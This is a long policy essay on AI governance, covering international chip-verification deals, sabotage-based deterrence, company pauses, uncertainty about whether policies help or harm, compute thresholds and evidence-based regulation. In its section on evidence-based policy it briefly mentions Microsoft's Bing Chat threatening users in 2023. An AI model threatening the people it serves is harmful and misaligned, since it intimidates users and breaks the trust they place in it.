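The comparison with nuclear inspections is less encouraging in other ways. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq did secret nuclear weapons work at a site that IAEA inspectors were visiting regularly. The agency later got broader powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that accept them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI inspectorate would also need the power to change its thresholds without negotiating a new treaty each time, because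 the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

Inspection only detects cheating, so an agreement also needs a way to respond to it. The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed pairing an international AI agency with an agreement to supply the best chips only to countries that accept oversight. Withholding chips is an easy penalty to impose, but it will have less effect on China as Chinese chips improve.

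Deterrence proposals rely on a much harsher response, the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI capable of dominating it. A threatened state would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks, then perhaps by bombing data centres if those failed. Every leading country could expect this, so each would have a reason to hold back.

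MAIM is attractive because it needs no trust and no treaty, and because large data centres are hard to hide or defend. But nuclear deterrence mostly involves responding to an attack that everybody can see, whereas under MAIM a president would have to decide from intelligence reports whether another country's research was about to become decisive. If the reports were exaggerated, the president might start a war over an ordinary training run. If AI research sped up as much as some forecasts suggest, the president might have only weeks to decide. Marsh thinks sabotage would gain much less time than a deal and could plausibly lead to a third world war.

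Plan A includes a similar threat but adds inspection and open research, so each side should have better evidence before it acts. It would still be dangerous, because keeping the threat credible would require both countries to leave some of their most valuable infrastructure open to attack, and a terrorist or a third country might exploit that.

### If the deal ends, or works too well

A country could also openly leave the agreement. If it had a million chips in inference-only data centres, removed the controls and connected the chips, it could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about a month. Nuclear negotiators call the equivalent period "breakout time". Other governments would have little time to agree on a response, especially if their own companies also wanted to resume training.

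The danger of a collapse grows while the deal lasts, because factories keep making chips. If the deal collapsed in, say, 2035, everybody would start racing again with more computing power and better algorithms than in 2029. The delay would still have been useful if researchers had used it to learn how to control more capable systems. Otherwise, the race would probably be faster and more dangerous than the one the deal interrupted. Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by making the controls slow to remove, limiting chip production, or spreading data centres across several countries, but each of these would make the deal more expensive.

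A deal that held would create a different problem, because somebody would control nearly all the world's advanced computing. Aguirre uses "governor" for whoever issues the licences that keep chips running. A governor could withhold a licence to shut down a dangerous model, but could also withhold one from a newspaper, an opposition party or a small country. If the United States and China held this role jointly, other countries would have little protection.

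AI Futures takes this danger seriously, and fears that without a deal a tiny group, or even one person, could control the only superintelligences for some months. Public research and dozens of competing companies would make that less likely, but they would not restrain the officials who run the verification system. Those officials would need narrow powers, published decisions and a body that could overrule them, similar to the domestic checks that Amodei and others have proposed. Marsh worries more about Plan B, under which leaders could cite rivalry with China to justify keeping the best models to themselves.

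### Slowing down alone

A company could also slow down on its own. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. The office complained in September 2026 that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

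On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

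The AI Futures Project estimated the effect in December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Its forecasters' median estimate was that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 6% of the delay. The group favours an international deal, and a low estimate supports its case. But a small effect is also to be expected, because competitors keep working during the delay, and Anthropic's own researchers can make progress on other things and catch up afterwards.

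The delay might achieve more than its length in days suggests. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the model, and other companies may find it easier to delay now that a leading one has done so. But if every leading company waits for the others, very little will happen. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. At present, neither could tell whether a laboratory in another country had really stopped.

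## Uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm

Most of the detailed proposals described so far date from 2023 or later. Before then, many of the people who worried most about advanced AI avoided recommending particular policies. The oldest reason they gave was that they couldn't tell whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe.

Not knowing whether a policy would help or harm is worse than not knowing whether it will pass. Campaigners who fail to get a useful law have wasted their time, but they make the world worse if they succeed in getting a harmful one.

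### Flynn's case for waiting

Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) is an early and unusually frank version of the argument. Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He reported a wide consensus among them that, apart from a few robust recommendations, nobody should propose concrete AI policy prematurely.

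He thought nobody could yet say whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, or whether they should set up a national AI laboratory or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A mistake would be hard to correct, because people who have just lobbied for a law can rarely get the legislature to pass its exact opposite.

Flynn had also heard thoughtful colleagues tentatively argue that openness, competition law and public attention to AI risk might do harm, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might do good. He found these arguments very counter-intuitive but couldn't rule them out, so he stopped trusting his usual rules of thumb.

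Flynn's remedy was "disentanglement research", his term for turning a confused subject into questions other researchers can answer. His colleague Ben Garfinkel suggested mapping the ways AI might develop, so that people could say a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. Flynn expected concrete recommendations to follow once a few gifted people had done enough of this work. He thought most others should build their careers and be ready to act.

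He recommended that governments fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He also tentatively suggested joint government research projects in fairly neutral countries. This fourth recommendation was the only one specific enough to attract practical criticism. Another researcher, Miles Brundage, pointed out that big new projects might leak information and politicise the subject, and that subsidising developers who accept inspections might work better.

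One commenter doubted that disentanglement would produce useful advice. The commenter wrote that if ten clever effective altruists theorised about the medical establishment, someone with years of experience in medicine could refute the results in minutes. AI policy also depends on complicated institutions, so people might learn more by working inside them. This seems right, and it fits the experience of the Washington drafters who learned only from NIST's staff that the agency didn't want enforcement work. Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so it is better evidence of what people thought in 2017 than of his present views.

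### Advice on direction instead of policies

Flynn also helped develop a way to give advice without choosing policies. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) try to stay fairly neutral between political outlooks and ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change each of them. They call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way that position should move.

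Their example is economic equality. Someone who gives it an emphasis of X today should give it an emphasis of f(X) in the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. In the simplest case, f adds the same amount for everybody. If a libertarian gives equality 2 points out of 10, a socialist gives it 7, and f adds 2, they end up at 4 and 9. They disagree as much as before, but both give equality more emphasis.

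The libertarian might accept the change because superintelligence could make the world so rich that a decent income for everyone would take a tiny fraction of its resources. People who never agreed to the risks of AI would also have a claim to some of the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues derive twelve aims this way, including better safety techniques, protection for any digital minds that can suffer, and governments that can decide quickly.

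This is a good way to find common ground between people with different values, but most of Flynn's open questions were about consequences. A minister could agree that AI safety deserves more weight and still not know whether licensing large models would improve it. Some of the aims also conflict. The list includes both speedy AI progress and a generally cautious approach, and the arrows don't show how much of one to give up for the other. Bostrom and colleagues accept that turning the aims into concrete policy options would take more work.

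### What a chance of harm does to a grant

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, used the term "sign uncertainty" in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). It means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, as distinct from not knowing whether anyone can achieve it.

Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might make AI companies more careful, but it might also give an advantage to developers in countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Similarly, speeding up AI might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources by increasing economic growth, but it would leave less time to solve the safety problems.

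A footnote gives an example of how a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 per unit. Now suppose it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40% chance of achieving nothing. The expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and the cost rises to $50,000 per unit, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm.

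If the chance of harm is p, the expected value is 40 − 100p.

| Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 10% | 30 | About $33,000 |
| 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 0 | No expected benefit |
| 50% | −10 | Expected harm |

A policy's value becomes negative once harm is more likely than benefit. If the possible harm were twice as large as the possible benefit, a 20% chance of harm would cancel the benefit.

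A funder will turn down the grant well before that point, because it could spend the money on something else. If it refused to pay more than $40,000 per unit, it would do so once the chance of harm passed 15%, even though it still expected the grant to do good. Muehlhauser wrote that sign uncertainty often lowered a goal's value so much that Open Philanthropy did not prioritise it. He met the problem more often in AI governance than in grants for technical safety research. In 2020 he had no concrete list of goals worth pursuing, because his views were still changing too much.

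The same arithmetic makes research look valuable. With a 20% chance of harm, a study that revealed the outcome in advance would let the funder avoid the harmful cases, raising the expected benefit from 20 units back to 40. With a 40% chance, the expected benefit would rise from zero to 40. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy put so much of its money into research, training and careers. But the argument depends on a study being able to predict the outcome, which may be impossible for AI policy.

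### Doing nothing can also do harm

A funder that rejects a grant keeps its money for a better one, but a legislature that rejects a bill keeps the existing law, which may be worse than the bill. In the fifth row of the table, making the grant and not making it are equally likely to be a mistake, so uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm doesn't by itself favour inaction. It only removes the reason to spend money on action. We don't know whether stricter Western regulation would reduce the danger, or whether light regulation would.

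A commenter on Flynn's post, who claimed an inside view of Washington, objected on the more practical grounds that governments would make AI policy anyway, so if careful people stayed silent, officials would take advice from people who had thought less about the risks. Early proposals also attract critics, who can find mistakes before a proposal becomes law.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 post opens with a very specific policy as its example of success, the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and other researchers wrote a report on the danger, and Carter briefed two senators and then stayed to help their staff draft the bill. The senators built a consensus within about a month, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the story only to show how much good technology policy can do. It was also much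 clearer that this policy would help than it usually is for AI policies, since almost everyone in Washington wanted to keep Soviet warheads from going missing.

### Little consensus, and few people looking

The following year, Muehlhauser, writing under the forum username lukeprog (2021), reported in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people. He found "very little consensus" among them on which goals would do more good than harm. They didn't even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the field and brought more views.

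He advised people to build credibility and prepare for a "crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. His best guess was that it would begin between 2025 and 2060. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, so crunch time may already have begun. The advice to prepare for it is therefore a weaker reason to stay silent than it was in 2021.

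Muehlhauser had warned that several people, including him, had tried to work out which goals were worth pursuing, with little success. A commenter called weeatquince disagreed and thought hardly anyone had seriously tried. There were few public lists of plausible goals and few scenario exercises, and staff at several leading institutes had said that nobody was doing this kind of policy research. Weeatquince had found good goals fairly easily. One was to make sure that the people responsible for AI decisions in a crisis were well equipped to make them, for instance by setting clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software.

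Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of this work existed but was private, and that it had usually failed to persuade people who didn't already agree with its conclusions. Even making governments better informed about AI lacked unanimous support, because some people feared it would do harm and others thought it wouldn't matter much. Only the first objection concerns whether the policy would help or harm, and the second is a poor reason to keep quiet about an inexpensive policy.

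Both of them were probably partly right, but later evidence supports weeatquince's complaint. In 2023 Michael Aird, who helped lead AI governance research at Rethink Priorities, said in Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* that his team was collecting concrete policies the US government might adopt within five to ten years. He found it odd that nobody had already put them in one database. It is hard to know that few policies are clearly good before anyone has listed the candidates. Private analysis also can't build much agreement, because most people who might improve it never see it.

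### What the 2022 survey found

In autumn 2022, Rethink Priorities tried to measure the disagreement by surveying specialists, and 107 of the 229 it invited responded. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated how excited or worried they would be if Open Philanthropy spent about $5 million a year on each of 53 intermediate goals for at least five years.

Aird named five of the goals with the most support:

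- securing and monitoring very large computing clusters around the world;
- convincing more people at leading AI companies in democracies that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous;
- increasing US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips;
- improving coordination between the leading companies;
- making war between great powers less likely.

Respondents also favored making AI companies more liable for harm and publishing fewer research results immediately. They disliked more government spending on general AI research and development, along with several other goals that would mainly speed up AI.

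Opinions varied a good deal around these averages. Aird put the standard deviation at 1.3 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one respondent in eight would still worry about a goal that averaged 1, and a goal that averaged zero would excite about a third of respondents and worry another third. Respondents also weren't very sure of their answers. On average, they placed themselves near the middle of a scale of how likely further research was to change their minds.

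Specialists disagreed more deeply over how the world should handle advanced AI as a whole. Aird had the impression that most of them found most of the plans plausible, but that some would call a particular plan hopeless or reckless. One plan relies on a coalition led by the United States to stop dangerous development, another on a broad international agreement, and a third on the leading companies restraining themselves. Telling governments about the dangers would help the first two plans, but it might damage the third if officials imposed rigid rules before the companies had worked out good practices.

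The survey therefore supports a weaker claim than Muehlhauser's. Specialists were far from unanimous, but on average they favoured several goals, even though they saw ways any of them could go wrong. Muehlhauser had written that Open Philanthropy didn't need a consensus before it acted. Two of the popular goals, on chip security and large clusters, resembled ideas in the list he published in 2023.

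More than half the people invited to take the survey didn't reply. The team left out most of the goals it considered bad, so the list was more attractive than a random selection would have been. Respondents were also judging goals pursued by a funder they probably trusted to be careful, and they might have been more worried about Congress pursuing the same goals. A Rethink Priorities researcher later acknowledged that the survey had some odd omissions because it came before ChatGPT. The survey measured only agreement, which doesn't show that the popular goals would work.

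Later surveys about safety measures found much more agreement. In a 2023 study of best practices for AI laboratories, summarised in GovAI's *New Survey*, 49 of the 50 practices had support from a majority of the experts. Only 16.2% disagreed with the most disputed practice, avoiding sudden jumps in capability. The experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) emphasised outside scrutiny, testing before harm occurs, and transparency.

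These findings are consistent with the 2022 survey. An expert can believe that every company should test its models and still fear that a law requiring tests would drive development abroad. But the findings make it harder to defend vagueness about what such a law should require. If experts agree on what a careful company does, they can describe it in detail and argue separately about whether to make it compulsory.

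### Export controls and the AI Futures post

Uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm was still shaping advice in 2025. In his post on US policy for the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh was entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies, including a chip registry and a joint committee of Congress. He discussed five others that he could not confidently endorse.

| Policy | How it might help | How it might backfire |
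|---|---|---|
| Data centres that can resist foreign spies | Thieves would find it much harder to steal models | Outsiders would see less of what companies are doing, and companies would have more reason to race |
| Preparing to sabotage rival data centres | The United States could gain a lead and use it to press for a deal | China might protect its sites better or attack first |
| Export controls on AI chips | China would have less computing power if advanced AI arrived soon | Smuggling would increase, and China would build up its own chip industry |
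| Export controls on chipmaking machines | China would take longer to make its own advanced chips | China might develop its own machines sooner |
| A "Manhattan Project" for AI | American companies might stop racing one another | Power would become more concentrated, and the government might run the project badly |

The first row contains a version of the argument for weak cybersecurity that Flynn had found strange eight years earlier. Weak security works a little like transparency, because rivals who can see each other's work have less reason to fear what the others are doing.

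Opinions within AI Futures differed on export controls. Aird had explained the problem in 2023, a few months after the United States imposed strict controls on chip sales to China. The controls probably helped the plan for a US-led coalition, because more of the world's computing power would stay in friendly countries. They probably hurt the plan for a broad international agreement by increasing tension, although they might also give the United States something to bargain with.

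Marsh adds that a stronger American position could make a deal either easier or harder to reach. Suppose, as an invented example, that a deal would give the two countries 100 units of benefit to divide, while in a race the United States would expect 40 and China 20. Neither would accept less from a deal than it expects from racing, so they have 40 units to bargain over. If controls raised the American figure to 65 and cut the Chinese figure to 10, only 25 units would be left, and agreement would be harder. If the figures instead became 50 and 5, 45 units would be left, and agreement would be easier. The result depends on whether the controls help the United States more than they hurt China, which nobody can measure with much confidence.

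Some of the disagreement comes from unclear goals. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about what the chip controls were meant to achieve. Politicians could support them because they would hurt China, without settling what would count as success. Nobody can work out whether a policy helps without deciding what it is for. Stating the purpose clearly in the rules would fix that, whereas more research on chips wouldn't.

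Four years of experience haven't settled the question either, because the evidence from China's chip industry is still mixed. Flynn advised waiting until the strategic picture was clear, but it may never be clear enough to answer a question like this.

Aird suggests a more useful rule, which is to compare an action's likely benefits and harms, consult others, and be most careful with actions that are hard to reverse. Almost any action could plausibly do harm, so that possibility alone isn't a reason to do nothing. By this standard, export controls deserve a lot of caution. It is much harder to see how requiring companies to report serious incidents would cause a catastrophe.

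Advisers who are uncertain about a policy can also publish it in detail and state the conditions under which they would support it. Garfinkel's scenarios were meant to make this possible, and Marsh's table of doubts comes close to it. AI Futures later published a far more detailed plan, in 2026, despite its internal disagreements.

Redesigning a policy can sometimes reduce the uncertainty about whether it would help or harm. Marsh prefers a version of export controls that would let companies sell chips abroad if the chips contained suitable verification hardware. The United States would have a better idea of where the exported chips were if it raced with China, and inspectors could use the same hardware to check a deal if the two countries made one. The policy could still backfire if Chinese buyers distrusted the hardware and turned to domestic chips even faster, so an early version could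 start with a small number of chips and a date for reviewing sales.

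## The argument that it is too early to legislate

A government can know what it wants from AI companies and still not know which rule would achieve it. Almost everybody agrees that a model shouldn't help someone make a pathogen, but in 2023 nobody knew which models could do this, how to test for it, or which safeguards would work. This differs from uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm, because the goal is clear. The usual advice is to wait until the right rule is also clear before legislating.

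### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the standard version of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can't tell what harm it will do, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time the harm is obvious, businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

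People often cite the dilemma as a reason to wait, but its second half is an equally good reason to start early. Collingridge wanted governments to act in ways they could later correct. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he advised keeping several options open, moving in small steps, and preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to fix. He distrusted projects with long lead times, huge units and specialised infrastructure, which describes the largest AI data centres well.

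The dilemma is also less severe for some technologies than for others. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviewed about four decades of experience. He found that regulators managed many new products well because they emitted familiar pollutants. Regulators also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where failures are hard to predict but a limited number of competent operators can build in several layers of protection. Parson put AI among the harder cases because the term covers so many different activities that a rule can easily cover too much and too little at once.

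Frontier AI now looks somewhat easier to control than that, since only a few companies build it and they need enormous data centres. But in Parson's successes, regulators often acted late, after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. Acting late works if the early damage is tolerable and somebody can stop it, but nobody can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded.

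### Why Anthropic asked for so little, and what changed

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei describes how the Collingridge dilemma affected people who worried about AI. They expected AI to transform almost every area of policy within a few years, but most officials saw something closer to a new consumer app. Even willing officials would have struggled to write good rules, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. A law written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks.

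Many safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore asked for measures that would leave policy choices open for later. They wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, the government to restrict chip exports, and researchers to collect data on jobs. Amodei writes that these measures weren't enough but "have felt like all that was possible".

Amodei thinks the evidence changed in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He believes biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may come not long after. He now wants binding tests and a power to block releases.

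The account is plausible, but it combines two reasons for caution, that nobody knew the right rule and that officials weren't interested. Only the first is Collingridge's problem. The second fits some places better than others, since California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and the European Union was already finishing a much broader law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objects that much of what Amodei was requesting by September 2026 was already law in Europe.

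Europe's experience also gives some support to the case for waiting. The European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and sorted AI systems mainly by how people would use them. The draft missed general-purpose models, which became the most important kind of AI. Governments and the European Parliament later had to add a chapter on them, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). But because a draft existed, legislators could amend it instead of starting again, and the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

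### Protecting the people who will have to decide

Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, goes further than Amodei. He expects a gap, probably of some years, between when human-level AI is widely used and when superintelligence arrives. He argues that politicians will only take drastic proposals seriously and know enough to judge them during that gap. He thinks most specific policies for superintelligence written now will miss the point, and that earlier attempts mostly proved inapplicable and were easy to misread.

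He worries more that governments will be unable to choose well when the time comes. Office workers who lose their jobs might demand crude crackdowns. Countries without access to the best AI could fall behind and become desperate enough to start a war, and legislatures might not understand what is happening. He would start by protecting the policymaking environment by studying AI's effects on jobs, bringing unions and political parties into the debate, spreading access to AI among countries, and making sure governments understand the technology.

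Most of this would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. The claim about specific policies is weaker. Leicht says his argument doesn't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion, because they don't expect the gap he describes. The argument is also stronger for some policies than for others. Rules for how a superintelligence should behave may well not suit the system that gets built, but the value of a chip registry or whistleblower protection doesn't depend much on what that system is like.

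A law can also be worth drafting before it is time to pass it. If politics becomes as chaotic as Leicht expects, officials will have little time to draft carefully, so they will need texts that other people have already criticised. Leicht's own proposals would benefit from being drafted in detail and criticised early, since none of them specifies an agency, a law or a budget.

### How two compute thresholds aged

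Compute thresholds are a good test of the case for waiting, because policymakers chose precise numbers in 2023 and the technology kept changing. The European threshold is 10^25 operations, and President Biden's executive order used 10^26 for most models until President Trump revoked it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two growth rates relevant to these numbers, besides the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms mentioned earlier. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools or reason for longer, contribute roughly another factor of three a year, though this figure is an informal estimate from Anthropic.

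Suppose a regulator had set a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023, when European negotiators settled on theirs. The table shows how that threshold would have to change under three different aims.

| Aim of the threshold | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with the largest training runs | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Cover the same performance, counting better algorithms | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
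| Cover the same performance, counting later improvements too | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^22 |

The figures are rough because progress differs between skills, but the thresholds for the first two aims are now about 2,500 times apart. A regulator should raise the threshold to watch only the leading companies, or lower it if the concern is a fixed level of danger. If the American threshold were the starting point, every resulting threshold would be ten times as large.

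Costs have fallen as well. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million if each H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. Based on the second row of the table, a company could now match the 2023 model for about $500,000. Both thresholds also count only the computation used in training, while companies increasingly get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

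The American threshold may never have covered a released model, though companies did have to report plans for models above it. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, a month after the order ended. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, ten times the number that CSIS counted in May 2026. Epoch AI has also listed 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25, nearly twice CSIS's count. Many companies don't publish how much computation they used, so researchers sometimes have to infer it from test scores. A regulator who relied on public information would have the same problem.

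Both rules allowed for updates. Under the executive order, the Commerce Department could change the technical conditions without asking Congress, but the next president had the power to cancel the whole order and did so. The European rule is more durable. Article 51 of the EU AI Act only presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is equally capable or influential, including after a warning from its scientific panel. It can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

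So far, the Commission has not used this power to change the threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, while Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision that would let companies rebut the presumption, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

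Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that early rules lock everyone into the assumptions of the people who wrote them. He says SB 1047's compute threshold was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. But the bill would have let a state agency reset the threshold from 2027. The record of these thresholds better supports giving someone a deadline to update the number than having no number. The Commission knew its threshold was ageing and had the power to change it, but had no deadline for deciding.

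### How much evidence to demand

People who think it is too early to legislate often ask for "evidence-based" policy. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen coauthors argued that "highly committal" measures should require strong evidence of the risks they address. They called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This request is sensible, because an expensive rule against a model achieves little if the model only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library.

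Politicians made the argument more bluntly. Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues opposed SB 1047 partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and Governor Newsom's veto message called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory. A good safety record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

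They also compare today's demands for proof with those that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They point out that five of Bommasani's sixteen coauthors had business affiliations that the original article didn't disclose. The article should have disclosed them. But someone with a business interest can still be right that the evidence for a particular rule is weak, so the comparison is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

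The best part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, such as releasing a certain kind of model. Process rules govern how they do it, for instance by making them register a model or document its risks. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

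Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures, including registering frontier models, outside risk assessments, records of computing power and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States only one, a national AI institute. American states have since required several others. Casper and colleagues also defend using compute thresholds to decide who must file these documents. If the threshold is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a minor problem compared with missing a dangerous model.

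Mandatory records would also reduce companies' incentive to stay ignorant of dangers, since every developer would have to keep them and judges could compare them. Lawyers often advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the document in court. Critics worry that the records would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

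The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues reserved the high standard of evidence for highly committal policy. They also wanted a registry and incident reports, though they didn't say what regulators should do about either. The main gap is that neither side specifies how much evidence would justify a substantive rule. Without that threshold, a government could collect reports for years while the two sides repeated the same argument over every new finding.

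### What can wait for better advice

Another reason to wait is that AI may soon give better advice than any human expert. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, there is little point in rushing to find new drugs without it. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, but have a few people learn about it now.

Their test for whether to work on a problem now is whether the problem, or the chance to solve it, will arrive before AI that can help. For example, someone might use a moderately capable system to seize control of a government, and a wiser system built later would then belong to that person. Early work is also worthwhile if it brings useful advice forward or gives more people access to it. A government could start now on changing the procurement rules that stop its officials from using the best models.

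Some chances to shape rules pass early because the first rules tend to last. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and the most recent major treaty on outer space has been in force for nearly 60 years. Other work, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing old government software, may still take years however good AI advisers become.

Some agreements to share the benefits of superintelligence are possible only while nobody knows which country will control it first. If the United States and China each thought they had some chance of getting there first, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. The average is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer this as a possibility in principle, and a real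 agreement would need some way to hold the winner to it.

The test is useful for sorting proposals, but it depends on forecasts of which abilities will arrive first, and those forecasts are unreliable. Officials might also ignore an excellent AI adviser, since they already choose many of their advisers for loyalty, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge.

### Rules written now and triggered later

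A government unsure whether to act now or wait can pass a conditional rule, which takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Legislators then debate the response before the emergency, and companies know what to expect. Anthropic's plan to match economic measures to the unemployment rate works roughly like this.

Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because models were not yet good enough at reflecting on their work and correcting their mistakes to convince him that a catastrophe was near. He publicly promised to change his position if they gained that ability. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September, and after a few weeks Ball decided that it met his condition. A year later he supported SB 53.

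Ball was unusually honest in setting this condition, but it applied only to his own opinion, so meeting it wouldn't change the law. o1 appeared less than three weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and almost sixteen months before SB 53 took effect. At the doubling rate that the UN's scientific panel reported, the tasks AI could handle would become between five and sixteen times as complex in those sixteen months. A law passed in advance, to take effect once Ball's condition was met, could have avoided most of the delay. One reader of his essay pointed out that waiting makes it clearer which policies are wise, but less certain that they can still pass.

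Triggers probably fail most often because people can't agree on whether the event has happened. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest marking the start of an intelligence explosion at the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's figures for 2026 are ambiguous on this measure. AI wrote most of the company's approved code but completed far less than half of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. The company also holds the data, so a regulator would need its own way to check.

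A trigger can also come too late. For example, one based on the incident reports that state laws require would usually take effect after somebody had been hurt.

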